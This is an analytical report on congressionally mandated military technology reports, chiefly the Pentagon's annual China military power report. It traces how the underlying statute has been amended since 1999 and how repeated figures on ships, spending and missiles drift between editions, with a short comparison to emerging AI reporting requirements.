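# What Recurring Military Technology Reports to Congress Teach About AI Assessments

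## What recurring reports to Congress are and which ones are examined here

A mandated report is one that a law requires an agency to send to Congress, either once or at set intervals. Federal bodies must send Congress thousands of these reports every year, on every part of government. Congress has long used them to follow military technology, including what a rival's forces can do, which technologies matter most for defense, and what a new weapon costs and whether it works. The best-known example is the Pentagon's annual report on China's military, usually called the China military power report, which Congress has required since 1999.

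Many of the military reports begin as a clause in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law. In *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's research staff, found 3,359 reporting requirements in the laws of the 115th Congress, which sat from 2017 to the start of 2019. More than half were in two NDAAs and two spending acts. CRS searched by keyword and warned that it had probably missed some. Nobody has a full list, and in 1981 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found an exact count of the reports agencies owed "virtually impossible".

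### The parts of a reporting clause

In a typical reporting clause, Congress names the official who must submit the report, sets a deadline, lists the contents, names the recipients and says whether the duty recurs. It often adds rules on secrecy. Section 1202 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2000, which created the China report, is a good example. The notes to the U.S. Code section *Secretary of Defense* contain its full text with amendments through December 2022, by which time fourteen laws had changed it.

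The Secretary of Defense writes the report, consulting other departments "as appropriate", and must submit it by January 31 each year. It goes to the armed services, foreign affairs and intelligence committees of each chamber. Naming specific committees affects who receives the report. The Congressional Research Service notes that a report addressed to Congress as a whole generally ends up with one committee in each chamber, and other interested members may never receive it.

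Most of the clause is a statutory checklist, the list of topics that each edition must cover. The China checklist has 13 numbered topics, from Taiwan to influence operations, and Congress wants analysis and forecasts of each "through the next 20 years". A few items require something countable: the size of the nuclear stockpile, missile inventories, and the number of malicious cyber incidents from China against Pentagon infrastructure. Far more require "developments", "trends" or "strategy", which an author can satisfy with either a paragraph or a chapter. The last item covers anything else the Secretary thinks significant. A detailed list makes the agency more likely to address what Congress cares about, but also gives it more work.

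Congress requires the China report in unclassified form and allows a classified annex for readers with security clearance. This makes the open part easier to circulate, but the clause doesn't specify which facts belong in which part, so the Pentagon has considerable discretion. Agencies may have no duty to publish an unclassified report unless Congress tells them to, and section 1202 contains no such instruction. The Pentagon publishes the report anyway, but it has deactivated some of the old links. Partly for that reason, Erickson (2025) compiled his own archive of every edition in *U.S. Department of Defense/War Annual Reports to Congress on China's Military Power*.

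A sunset is a date in law after which a reporting requirement ends unless Congress renews it. Under the 2022 text, the last China report is due on January 31, 2027. Congress can renew a requirement simply by changing the date. It used the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 to extend a similar annual report on Iran, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Countering Other Adversaries Legislative Summary*. The *China Military Power Transparency Act of 2025*, a bill from two U.S. senators, proposed moving the China report's end date to 2030.

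Section 1202, the China clause, sets no penalty for a late or thin report and requires no outside review. The Pentagon released the 2025 edition on December 23, almost eleven months after the January deadline. Congress has included such provisions in other laws. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2018, it froze half the money for upgrading the Army's M113 vehicles until the Army submitted its plan for them. A 2002 clause on military training ranges gives the head of GAO 90 days to evaluate each report the Pentagon submits.

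### Why Congress asks

The most obvious reason for these reports is that the executive branch knows things Congress does not. It runs the spy satellites and intelligence services, and no congressional committee can run its own. The 2025 China report, for instance, contains technical detail on China's missile warning system. Erickson, a professor at the Naval War College who has followed these reports for years, considers that detail exclusive to the report. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command center in three to four minutes.

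A written report also commits an agency to a position. The Department of Defense's first *Annual Report on the Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (2000) stated that China had "no ambitions to establish a military presence" in Europe, the Middle East, Latin America or Africa. By 2025, according to Erickson's summary, the Pentagon reported that China was operating a base in Djibouti and considering further sites in some combination of 21 countries. Because the report recurs, readers can see that the official view changed and ask whether China's aims had changed or the Pentagon had misread them.

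An official position is not necessarily a neutral finding. More than half of the preface to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) concerns American policy, and the preface describes relations with China under President Trump as "stronger than they have been in many years".

These reports also serve the public. Estep (2025), in *Make the Pentagon's China Report Really Matter*, argues that the report plays a vital part in public awareness of a military build-up that Beijing often keeps opaque. Some reporting requirements begin as a compromise between legislators who disagree about giving the executive a new power, and who can agree to grant it with a duty to report on its use.

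Critics have complained for decades that reporting requirements place an excessive and costly burden on agencies. They may be right, but nobody can calculate the total cost without an inventory of the reports, and Congress has struggled to find and end the ones that no longer serve their purpose. A sunset clause ends such reports without anyone having to find them.

### The China military power report

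Congress first requested the report in October 1999. It asked about the current and probable future course of military technology in the People's Liberation Army (China's armed forces), and the likely development of Chinese strategy, military organization and operational concepts, over the next 20 years. The Pentagon delivered the first edition on June 22, 2000. Its 23 pages covered China's strategy, its military doctrine and forces (including advanced technologies), and the security situation in the Taiwan Strait.

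Much of that edition was inference. China had not announced a grand strategy in the Western sense, so the Pentagon pieced one together from leaders' statements, planning documents and the writings of people affiliated with the government. Some judgments included dates. For example, the Pentagon wrote that Beijing believed it would, on current trends, become a "medium-sized" great power by 2050 at a minimum.

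The Pentagon produced no 2001 edition but has produced one for every year from 2002 to 2025, which makes 25 in all. Estep describes the 2024 edition as roughly ten times the length of the first; Erickson counts 182 pages, which is closer to eight times. The 2025 edition was much shorter, at 100 pages according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Length is a poor guide to quality, but a cut that large can leave readers with less data. Erickson found little in the 2025 edition on the size and make-up of the Chinese navy, for which outsiders would very much like official numbers.

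Estep, who worked on the Pentagon's Indo-Pacific policy team from 2022 to January 2025, writes that Congress, other agencies, foreign governments and outside experts regard the report as the most authoritative public evaluation of China's military. He is not a neutral judge, and a high reputation doesn't prove accuracy. He also thinks that such a long report often ends up backward-looking. The 2024 edition covered 2023 and "early 2024" but came out on December 18, 2024. Erickson regards some lag as unavoidable, since the Pentagon has to stop collecting information at some point and then review the text for public release. He adds that the record-late publication in 2025 probably made the lag worse.

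### The other reports

Several other series have run long enough, or failed clearly enough, to be worth examining alongside the China report. *Soviet Military Power*, in the last row, is a comparison case because no statute required it.

| Report | Author | Legal basis | Years | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militarily Critical Technologies List | Department of Defense | Export Administration Act of 1979 | 1980 to about 2011 | Technologies whose export could strengthen an adversary's military |
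| Defense critical technologies plans | Department of Defense | NDAA for fiscal year 1989 and later law | 1989 to the early 1990s | About 20 technologies that the Pentagon judged most important for future weapons |
| National critical technologies reports | A panel under the White House science office | NDAA for fiscal years 1990 and 1991 | 1991 to the late 1990s | Technologies essential to national security and economic prosperity |
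| Selected Acquisition Reports | Department of Defense | Defense authorization law of 1975 | Late 1960s to the present; mandatory since 1975 | Cost, schedule and performance of each major weapon program |
| Annual operational test report | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, Department of Defense | Defense authorization law of 1983 | Mid-1980s to the present | Whether weapons worked in realistic tests |
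| Pentagon reports on the war in Afghanistan | Department of Defense | Spending laws of 2003 and 2004, then several NDAAs | 2004 to about 2021 | Spending, security and the progress of the war |
| Quarterly reports on Afghanistan | Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction | NDAA for fiscal year 2008 | 2008 to 2025 | Audit of reconstruction, with data on Afghan forces and territory |
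| *Soviet Military Power* | Department of Defense | None (comparison case) | 1981 to 1991 | Soviet forces and weapons, for a general audience |

The first row doesn't quite fit, because it is a list that Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep for use in export control, and it was never mainly a report to Congress. But the Pentagon had to decide what counted as critical for hundreds of technologies and keep the answer current, and an AI report would have to do the same for one technology.

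The reports also differ in whose performance they cover. In the China report, the Pentagon describes another country's military, while in the early Afghanistan reports it described its own performance. Under 2003 and 2004 provisions in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense had to tell Congress every April and October how much the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had cost, what progress the military had made in preventing attacks on American personnel, and how the fighting was affecting readiness and recruitment. An official who writes that kind of report has an obvious interest in its findings. Congress created the positions of test director and inspector general largely because it wanted reports from people with less of a stake in the results.

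Reports on weapon costs measure growth against a baseline, or starting value. Suppose the Pentagon approves a missile at $1 million apiece and the price climbs to $1.5 million. The report shows growth of 50 percent until the Pentagon adopts $1.5 million as the new baseline, a step known as rebaselining, and the reported growth restarts from zero. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who sees only the later report will be misled about how much the price has risen.

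Metric drift is harder to spot. It happens when a repeated figure keeps its name but changes in what it measures or how well it measures it. For example, the count of cyber incidents in the China checklist would rise if the Pentagon got better at noticing intrusions, even if no more of them occurred.

The Pentagon started *Soviet Military Power* under Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and ended the series in 1991, by then retitled *Military Forces in Transition*. It chose the topics, timing and audience itself, so the series serves as a rough control for the China report. If the two share a fault, the wording of section 1202 is probably not the main cause.

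### The comparison with AI

Congress has begun to ask for AI reports in much the same way. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and told it to report repeatedly to Congress and the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the AI provisions in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, and members have proposed regular reports on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), another yearly report that Congress requires, also has a section on AI. As with the older reports, an agency has to describe a technology that keeps changing and that its owners partly conceal, for readers who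 mostly cannot check the description. But many of the owners of AI are American companies, which Congress can regulate, and a lag of a year matters more for an AI model than for an aircraft carrier.

How far the older record can guide AI reporting depends on the kind of evidence. The statutes show exactly what Congress asked for, but not what it received. Comparing editions reveals figures that disappeared or changed meaning, though the public text seldom gives the reason, and a missing number may be in the classified annex. Forecasts can be checked only where the Pentagon gave a quantity and a date, and even then the "actual" number of Chinese warheads is usually a later Pentagon estimate. GAO's auditors can read files and question officials, which no outside scholar can do. However, they tend to look where someone already suspects trouble, so their findings are better for explaining how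 reports fail than for estimating how often. When officials withhold data they used to publish, as they did in Afghanistan, outsiders can list what they lost but cannot weigh it against the harm that secrecy prevented. The evidence on influence is the weakest, because a hearing transcript can show that a senator quoted a report but almost never that the report changed the senator's vote.

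## How the law behind the China military report has changed since 1999

Congress has rewritten section 1202, the clause that requires the China military power report, so often that only fragments of the original wording survive. The list of topics the report must cover grew from eight in 1999 to thirteen after the December 2022 amendment, and those thirteen are divided into 34 lettered parts. Most of the 1999 topics remain in some form. The list does not include artificial intelligence, although Congress amended the clause four more times after it set up a national commission on AI in August 2018.

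### The eight topics of 1999

Much of the law's wording came from an earlier, one-time request. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) called for a report on China's military modernization, covering technology, strategy, organization and operational concepts "through 2015". Congress enacted a close variant, and the Department of Defense responded with *Future Military Capabilities and Strategy of the People's Republic of China* (1998).

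In 1999 Congress made the report annual and replaced the fixed horizon with a rolling one of 20 years. Because the end point moves forward a year with each edition, the Pentagon can satisfy the clause without revisiting earlier forecasts. If Congress had kept a fixed year, successive editions would have contained estimates for the same date, and readers could have seen how the estimates changed.

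The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress Pursuant to the FY2000 National Defense Authorization Act* (2000) quotes the law's general instruction, which covered military technology and Chinese "grand strategy, security strategy, and military strategy". Congress listed the eight topics below that instruction. The table shows what had happened to each topic by December 2022, using the law's item numbers. These run to 14 because there is no item 6.

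| Topic in 1999 | Place in the December 2022 text |
|---|---|
| Goals of Chinese grand, security and military strategy | Item 1, without "grand strategy" |
| Trends in strategy meant to make China the leading political power in the Asia-Pacific, with a presence in other regions | No direct equivalent; items 1 and 7 cover part of it |
| Security situation in the Taiwan Strait | Item 10 |
| Chinese strategy regarding Taiwan | Item 10 |
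| Size, location and capabilities of Chinese forces, with detail on those facing Taiwan | Items 5 and 10 |
| Developments in military doctrine, including preemptive strikes | Item 4, without the preemptive strikes |
| Efforts to obtain advanced technologies, including by espionage | Item 9 |
| Challenges in the past year to Taiwan's deterrent forces | Item 10 |

Four of the eight topics mentioned Taiwan. Only one was about technology itself, and it dealt more with how China acquired technology than with how its forces used it.

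### Fourteen amendments

Congress amended the clause in the NDAAs for fiscal years 2002, 2008, 2010, 2012 to 2015, and 2017 to 2023. It made changes in only three of the eleven annual acts for fiscal years 2001 to 2011, then in eleven of the next twelve. The U.S. Code gives the date and section number of each amendment but not its content, so a reader has to infer some of the later changes from the clause's wording.

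The early changes were narrow. In December 2001 Congress asked for an account of significant sales and transfers of weapons and military technology to China. In January 2008 it added China's "asymmetric capabilities", meaning ways for a weaker force to offset a stronger one, to the required topics and gave cyberwarfare as the example.

Section 1246 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2010, signed on October 28, 2009, changed the report's subject from China's "current and future military strategy" to "military and security developments". Congress also put the new phrase in the title, replacing the reference to China's military power, and the Pentagon used the new title for the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2010* (2010). "Security" covers topics that military strategy doesn't, such as coast guards, port investments and propaganda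 aimed at alliances, all of which Congress later added. The broader title didn't require these additions, but they would have fitted oddly in a report on military strategy.

Congress also removed "grand strategy" in 2009, and the phrase is missing from the instruction as the Pentagon quoted it in the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2013* (2013). The House text of 1997 had included the phrase, the law that produced the 1998 report left it out, and Congress restored it in 1999. Congress may have removed it because the Pentagon could only guess at the answer, but the text gives no reason.

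The other large change in section 1246 was to require the report to cover American policy toward China. The Pentagon now had to describe American engagement and cooperation with China on security, and to set out a strategy for contacts between the two militaries. Congress required the strategy in the first report due after the law took effect and updates in every later one. The provision setting this timetable refers to paragraph 11 of the list of required topics, so by late 2009 the list had grown from eight topics to at least eleven.

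Item 12 now covers military contacts and has seven lettered parts, more than any other item. The Secretary of Defense must summarize last year's contacts and the topics discussed, describe the contacts scheduled for the coming year, and assess what each side expects to gain. The Secretary must also certify whether any contact broke section 1201, a neighboring provision of the 1999 act that restricts what the Pentagon may show Chinese officers. About a fifth of the list's lettered parts therefore concern the Pentagon's own conduct, and the Pentagon has a stake in what the report says about it.

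In January 2013 Congress made several Chinese programs separate items on the list of topics the report must cover, among them the nuclear program and the space and counter-space programs (weapons and other means of attacking satellites). Congress had passed nine more amendments by the end of 2022. The parts of the law that mention the People's Liberation Army's theater commands or the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of overseas investment, must be later than the January 2013 act, because the army set up the commands in 2016 and China launched the initiative later in 2013. By December 2022 the list also covered the Chinese coast guard and maritime militia, relations with Russia and Iran, overseas bases, influence operations, and any part the army plays in mass surveillance, mass detention or forced labor.

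Congress also changed the form of the report. In the 2010 edition, the Pentagon quoted a requirement to report "in both classified and unclassified form". By 2022 the classified part was optional, so committee members with clearance were no longer guaranteed one. Congress still requires both versions of the national defense strategy, a separate Pentagon document. It also bars the unclassified version from being a summary of the classified one, a restriction that Section 1202 does not include.

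Congress can add a topic to the report shortly before the report is due. It applied the amendments of 2009, 2011, 2014 and 2016 to any report due on or after the day each was signed. Presidents often sign the NDAA in late December, and the China report is due on January 31, which leaves the Pentagon less than six weeks to cover a new topic. The Pentagon has had far longer in recent years only because it has delivered the report late.

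The Pentagon's reports don't always quote the current law. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2018* (2018) cited the latest amendment, which was then less than a year old. But the preface to the 2023 edition quoted an older version of the general instruction, which differs from the text as amended in 2022. The department may have reused the old preface text and still worked from the current list. Even so, the discrepancy is a reason to treat section 1202 as evidence of what Congress asked for and to look elsewhere for evidence of what it received.

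### Additions far outnumber deletions

Of the eight topics in the 1999 law, Congress has dropped only one as a separate item, China's bid for political leadership in Asia, and parts of it survive under other headings. Six of the thirteen items in the 2022 text have no counterpart in 1999: the army's role in the Party and the government, its foreign relations, maritime disputes, contacts with the American military, influence operations, and a catch-all item. Congress also expanded the topics it kept, none of which had lettered parts in 1999.

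The clearest deletion is the general topic of American "engagement and cooperation" with China on security matters, which Congress added in 2009. Only the military contacts remain in the 2022 text, probably because relations between the two countries had worsened a great deal by then. The word "asymmetric" is also gone, although the text still covers cyberwarfare, its main example, and at greater length.

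These counts are rough. Congress merges items as well as deleting them, as it did with Taiwan, and comparing only the first and last texts misses any topic that was added and then dropped in between. The missing item 6 could reflect a deletion, a merger or a numbering mistake. The editors of the U.S. Code mark the gap with "sic" but don't explain it. Even if the comparison misses several deletions, the overall direction of change is clear.

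Congress has been more willing to end whole reports. The 1999 act that created the China report also created an annual report on American military activities in Colombia, which Congress repealed in December 2011. An annual report on landmines, which Congress first ordered in 1997, ended in 2021 under a law passed in 2016. Both of the laws that ended those reports also amended section 1202, the China clause, but kept it in place.

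Members of Congress add topics more readily than they remove them because they can point to an addition as an achievement and leave the work to the Pentagon. Removing a topic gains a member almost nothing and risks making them look indifferent to a threat. The resulting list has no order of priority. It gives the size of China's nuclear stockpile one line, the same as the presence of its military attachés abroad, so report writers who are short of time or pages must decide for themselves which matters more.

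The list has grown, but it does not require the Pentagon to compare an edition with earlier ones, explain a changed figure, revisit an old forecast or state how confident it is in a judgment. Congress does require a look back in another annual report, which compares American and allied forces with those of potential adversaries and must examine trends over the previous five years. That requirement is in section 113 of title 10, to which the China clause is attached as a note.

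### How long new technologies took to reach the list

Any measure of delay depends on when a technology became important, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The table uses a public event to mark the date for each technology. For AI and biotechnology, the event is an act of Congress, which shows that legislators had noticed the technology by then.

| Technology | Public sign of importance | Place in section 1202 | Delay |
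|---|---|---|---|
| Space | China destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in January 2007 | On the list from 1999 as a technology China sought; separate item for space and counter-space programs from January 2013 | None for space technology; six years for counter-space programs |
| Cyber | Press reports in 2005 of intrusions into Pentagon networks from China | Named in January 2008 | About two and a half years |
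| AI | Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 | Not named in the December 2022 text | More than four years |
| Biotechnology | Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in December 2021 | Not named in the December 2022 text; two bills of September 2025 would add it | Almost four years before the bills |

The last two cases are hard to attribute to inattention, because Congress amended the China clause in the same acts that created the AI commission (the NDAA for fiscal year 2019) and the biotechnology commission (the NDAA for fiscal year 2022). The delay wasn't procedural either, since by then Congress was changing the clause every year. Different committees and staff write different parts of an NDAA, and they may not have connected the commissions with the clause. Or someone may have, and thought the existing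 wording was broad enough.

If so, they had a point, because item 9 requires the Pentagon to cover Chinese efforts to gain "information, communication, space, and other advanced technologies", which surely include AI. The Pentagon has also written about Chinese military AI without a specific instruction to do so. A delay in adding a technology to the checklist may therefore matter little if the agency already wants to discuss it.

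A specific request matters more when the agency would prefer to say less. For example, Congress first asked for developments in cyberwarfare, which the Pentagon could cover in a few general paragraphs. By 2022, Congress was asking for the number of incidents and an assessment of the damage that Chinese efforts to obtain technology had done to the Pentagon. Broad wording would allow an agency to publish this information, but the agency probably wouldn't volunteer it every year. Section 1202 doesn't ask for comparable details about AI, such as how many AI chips the Chinese military has obtained or which weapons use AI to select targets.

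### Room for topics that nobody requested

Only the last of the thirteen items is openly a catch-all, but ten of the other twelve state a broad subject and then list particular matters after the word "including". American courts normally read "including" as introducing examples, so the Pentagon may add others. Item 8, for instance, covers the development of China's "key military capabilities", and its examples include cyber, space and nuclear forces. An AI system for choosing targets would fit there without any change to the law.

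The two remaining items are also broad. One covers the goals, factors and trends that shape Chinese strategy, and the other covers doctrine, command structures and major operations. The clause therefore sets a loose minimum, and the report can include almost any military or security subject involving China.

The Pentagon used this kind of freedom early. Its 2002 report listed "gaps in knowledge of China's military power" first among the subjects it addressed, although none of the eight required topics called for it. Those gaps were arguably among the most useful things it could have told Congress about. Congress has since added dozens of specific items to the list, but a statement of gaps is not one of them, so the Pentagon could legally leave it out of any edition.

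### The end date and the attempts to move it

In September 2025, members of both chambers introduced bills to extend the reporting requirement from January 31, 2027, to January 31, 2030, which would add three more editions. Representative Brad Finstad introduced *H.R. 5180* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives on September 8, and Senator Catherine Cortez Masto introduced its companion, S. 2884, in the U.S. Senate ten days later.

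They would also lengthen the list, with five additions to its content:

- cooperation on nuclear technology and drones in China's relations with Russia and Iran
- purchases of foreign farmland, among the overseas investments that China could convert to military or intelligence use
- the likely role of Chinese cyber capabilities in a war with the United States
- biotechnology, and "emerging" as well as advanced technologies
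- China's likely intent in a conflict over Taiwan, and how it would carry out an invasion, a blockade or a campaign of economic warfare by cyber means

Neither bill would remove any topic, and neither mentions AI. Adding the word "emerging" would slightly broaden the existing phrase, but it would still cover AI only by implication. The Taiwan addition is the most demanding of the five because it calls for a judgment about how China would fight a particular war. The Pentagon may well put most of its answer in the classified annex.

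Congress did not pass either bill on its own, but it soon had another opportunity in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The House approved the final act by 312 votes to 112 on December 10, 2025, the Senate followed by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on December 18, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Congress renewed the Iran report in that act but seems to have left the China report's end date unchanged, judging by members' attempts to move it again in 2026. A House Armed Services Committee list of amendments, apparently from that year, includes one from Finstad to "modify and extend" the China report. The Senate Armed Services Committee put an extension to January 31, 2032 in its bill for fiscal year 2027. This evidence is indirect, and it would be almost as consistent with Congress having passed a short extension in the 2026 act and members then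 seeking a longer one.

The fiscal 2027 act was still unfinished in the latest available sources. The two bills are H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, the Senate bill had cleared only committee, according to Cooper and Burke's comparison of the two bills, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists texts from the House stage but no final act.

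As of early December 2026, eight weeks before the end date, there was no sign that Congress had enacted the extension. That isn't alarming by itself, since the previous year's act didn't pass the House in its final form until December 10. Members of both parties want the China report to continue, but its renewal is tied to a $1.15 trillion bill that passed the House by four votes.

Missing the date would do limited immediate harm, because the Pentagon would still owe the edition due on January 31, 2027, even if it delivered that edition months late. The January 2028 edition would be the first the law didn't require, so Congress could let the requirement lapse and restore it in the following NDAA without losing a year. If it didn't, the Pentagon could still publish on its own terms, as it did with *Soviet Military Power*.

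## What the China report's repeated figures show when editions are compared

To follow a figure in the China report over time, a reader has to compare editions. The newest of the 25 editions dates from December 2025. The next was due on January 31, 2026, but there was no sign of it by early December 2026.

A repeated figure can change for three reasons. China's military may have changed, for example by adding ships. The Pentagon may have learned more about forces that already existed. Or the Pentagon may have changed its counting rule, meaning what the figure includes and how it is measured. The last two reasons produce metric drift, where the figure changes even though China's military has not. A table of the figures doesn't show which reason applies.

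For example, the reported size of China's armed forces fell by almost a million between the 2023 and 2024 editions. In his extracts from the 2023 edition, Erickson (2024), in *U.S. Department of Defense Annual Reports to Congress on China’s Military Power*, quotes 2.185 million active troops, 1.17 million reservists and 660,000 paramilitaries, or about 4 million people. Erickson's summary of the 2024 edition gives 2.035 million, 510,000 and 500,000, or about 3 million. A real cut of that size within a year could hardly have gone unnoticed, so most of the difference almost certainly comes from better information or a new counting rule. Readers can't tell which from the totals.

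### Navy ships

The Pentagon's main figure for the Chinese navy is the size of its "battle force", which includes major surface warships, submarines, ocean-going amphibious ships, mine warfare ships, aircraft carriers and support ships. The total was about 355 in the 2021 edition, about 340 in 2022, and over 370 in both 2023 and 2024.

The navy's fleet shrank from 355 ships to 340 in 2022 because it had given some of its small warships, called Jiangdao corvettes, to the coast guard. The navy had built 72 of them. In 2021 it transferred the oldest ones, likely 22, probably because they lacked the towed sonar that helps a ship find submarines, according to the Department of Defense's 2024 edition. Losing 22 ships would have left 333, so the navy must have gained about seven others.

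This was a real change, but only in who owned the ships. China had as many hulls as before, and its coast guard is the force that rams Philippine ships and fires water cannon at them in the South China Sea. A reader who didn't know about the transfer would conclude from the totals that the navy was shrinking, when it was still growing.

The counting rule affects the total more than the transfer did. The battle force leaves out about 60 Houbei missile boats, small coastal craft that carry anti-ship missiles. The Department of Defense discloses this, and including the boats would raise the 2024 total to more than 430. But a naval table in the same edition's appendix includes the missile boats and omits mine warfare and support ships. Without the missile boats and the coast guard, its rows add up to 272, about 100 short of the battle force. The table also counts three aircraft carriers, although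 its note limits it to operational ships and the main text describes two carriers in operation and a third on sea trials.

The rise of at least 30 ships between the 2022 and 2023 editions is harder to interpret. China builds warships quickly, but 30 is a lot for one year, and readers can't tell from the two totals alone how many of the ships were new.

The 2024 edition has the opposite problem, because its naval figures barely change from the previous year's. Erickson's extracts from the 2023 edition contain the same total of "over 370" ships, the same "more than 140" major surface warships, the same 60 submarines and the same forecasts of 395 ships by 2025 and 435 by 2030. Readers can see this repetition only by comparing the two editions. New ships and retirements may have roughly cancelled out, or officials may have carried the numbers over. "Over 370" is too imprecise to show which happened.

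### Military spending

China publishes a defense budget, but it leaves out several large categories of military spending. The Pentagon therefore estimates the total, and it has changed the form of that estimate more than once. In the 2013 edition, it estimated 2012 spending at $135 billion to $215 billion. In the 2014 edition, it wrote only that 2013 spending had exceeded $145 billion. Because the second figure is a minimum, comparing the two doesn't show whether spending rose or fell.

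The two latest editions allow a better test, because both contain an estimate for 2024.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total for 2024 | $330 billion to $450 billion | $304 billion to $377 billion |
| Excess over the official budget | 40% to 90% | 32% to 63% |
| Official budget given | $220 billion, for 2023 | $231 billion, for 2024 |
| Stated basis | A survey of several models, using market exchange rates and purchasing power parity | The official budget plus a list of other items |

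Since both ranges describe the same year, a change in Chinese spending cannot explain the gap between them. Either the Pentagon learned more or it changed its counting rule, and the stated methods suggest that the rule changed. Purchasing power parity adjusts for the fact that pay and many goods cost less in China than the exchange rate implies, which usually makes Chinese spending look larger. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) explains the new estimate by listing what the Pentagon added to the official budget (the paramilitary police, provincial security, veterans, mobilization, defense research and capital spending) and does not mention this adjustment. The top of the range fell, as it would if the Pentagon had dropped the adjustment.

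The 2025 method is easier to follow, and its range is almost $50 billion narrower. But the Pentagon doesn't mention the earlier range when it gives the new one. Someone who took the top figure from each edition would report that Chinese military spending fell by $73 billion, or 16 percent, in a period when the official budget grew by 5.2 percent after inflation.

Some figures within the 2024 edition also don't match. Adding 40 to 90 percent to $220 billion gives $308 billion to $418 billion, not the published $330 billion to $450 billion. Working backward from the published range gives an official budget of about $236 billion, which is closer to the 2024 budget than to the 2023 one. The Department of Defense labels the range a 2024 estimate in one place, but a page earlier gives it in a paragraph about the 2023 budget. The edition may have mixed figures from the two years.

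The choice of measure can matter as much as the method. In December 2026, a Washington consultancy reported that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. This is consistent with the Pentagon's view that China is the world's second-largest military spender, because equipment is only part of total spending.

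### Missiles

The missile table looks like the most exact of the three series. This is the version in the main text of the 2024 edition:

| Category | Range | Launchers | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) | Over 5,500 km | 550 | 400 |
| Intermediate-range ballistic missiles | 3,000 to 5,500 km | 250 | 500 |
| Medium-range ballistic missiles | 1,000 to 3,000 km | 300 | 1,300 |
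| Short-range ballistic missiles | 300 to 1,000 km | 300 | 900 |
| Ground-launched cruise missiles | Over 1,500 km | 150 | 400 |

The Department of Defense gives 500 ICBM launchers instead of 550 in the appendix, a hundred pages later. Every other number is the same, and the department does not explain the difference.

The word "launcher" also covers both vehicles and silos. Most of the shorter-range missiles sit on vehicles that can reload and fire again, so those rows have more missiles than launchers. The ICBM row has fewer missiles than launchers because many of its launchers are silos. China had probably finished three fields with at least 300 new silos in 2022, but the Pentagon was confident only that China had loaded some of them.

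In the 2021 edition, the ICBM row listed just 100 launchers. All three reasons probably contributed to the increase since then: China dug the silos, American analysts found them, and the Pentagon decided to count them whether or not they held a missile. A careful reader of the 2024 edition could work out that some launchers were empty, but not how much of the increase the empty ones accounted for.

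Changes of category are harder to notice. The DF-27 is a ballistic missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, which straddles the 5,500-kilometer line between intermediate-range missiles and ICBMs. In the 2024 edition, the Pentagon wrote that China "may have deployed" it and that it could belong in either category. The 2025 edition lists it as a fielded conventional ICBM for use against land targets and ships, which Erickson notes no earlier edition had done. China may have put the missile into service between the two editions, or the Pentagon may have become surer that it was already in service. Many readers take "ICBM" to mean a nuclear weapon aimed at a distant country, but if the Pentagon adds the DF-27 to the ICBM row, an increase in that row could partly reflect conventional missiles for sinking ships.

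Newer figures have the same weakness. In April 2026 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, told Congress that China had added 50 DF-26 intermediate-range missiles in 2025 and now had 550, according to The Washington Times (2026). That fits the 2024 table, where the 500 intermediate-range missiles are all versions of the DF-26. The newspaper also reported an "expansion" to 3,450 missiles of all ranges. The 2024 table adds up to 3,500 with cruise missiles and 3,100 without them. China's arsenal therefore either shrank by 50 or grew by 350, depending on whether the agency counted cruise missiles.

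A note under a table can prevent this kind of confusion. The range of the PL-17, an air-to-air missile, appears as 400 kilometers in the 2024 edition and 1,400 in the 2025 edition. A note under the 2025 table explains that ranges for air-launched weapons now include the distance the aircraft can fly before firing, so readers don't need another source to see that the increase didn't come from a better missile.

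### What the Pentagon cut and added

The Pentagon did not spread the cuts in the 2025 edition evenly. The contents pages show where they fell.

| Part | Pages in 2024 | Pages in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China's strategy | 43 | 8 |
| Forces and capabilities | 68 | 24 |
| Operations near China and abroad | 35 | 21 |
| Spending, industry and technology | 9 | 9 |
| Contacts between the two militaries | 3 | Included in the strategy chapter |
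| Special topics | 5 | 6 |
| Main text in total | 163 | 68 |
| Appendix, without the glossary | 3 | 23 |

The main text shrank by 58 percent, while the technology chapter kept its length. The Pentagon also moved maps and charts of military units from the chapters to the appendix. The contents page no longer has separate headings for the army, navy, air force and rocket force, or for special operations forces, energy strategy, the Arctic, and biological and chemical research. Some of that material may still appear under broader headings, but readers can no longer look for it in the same place each year.

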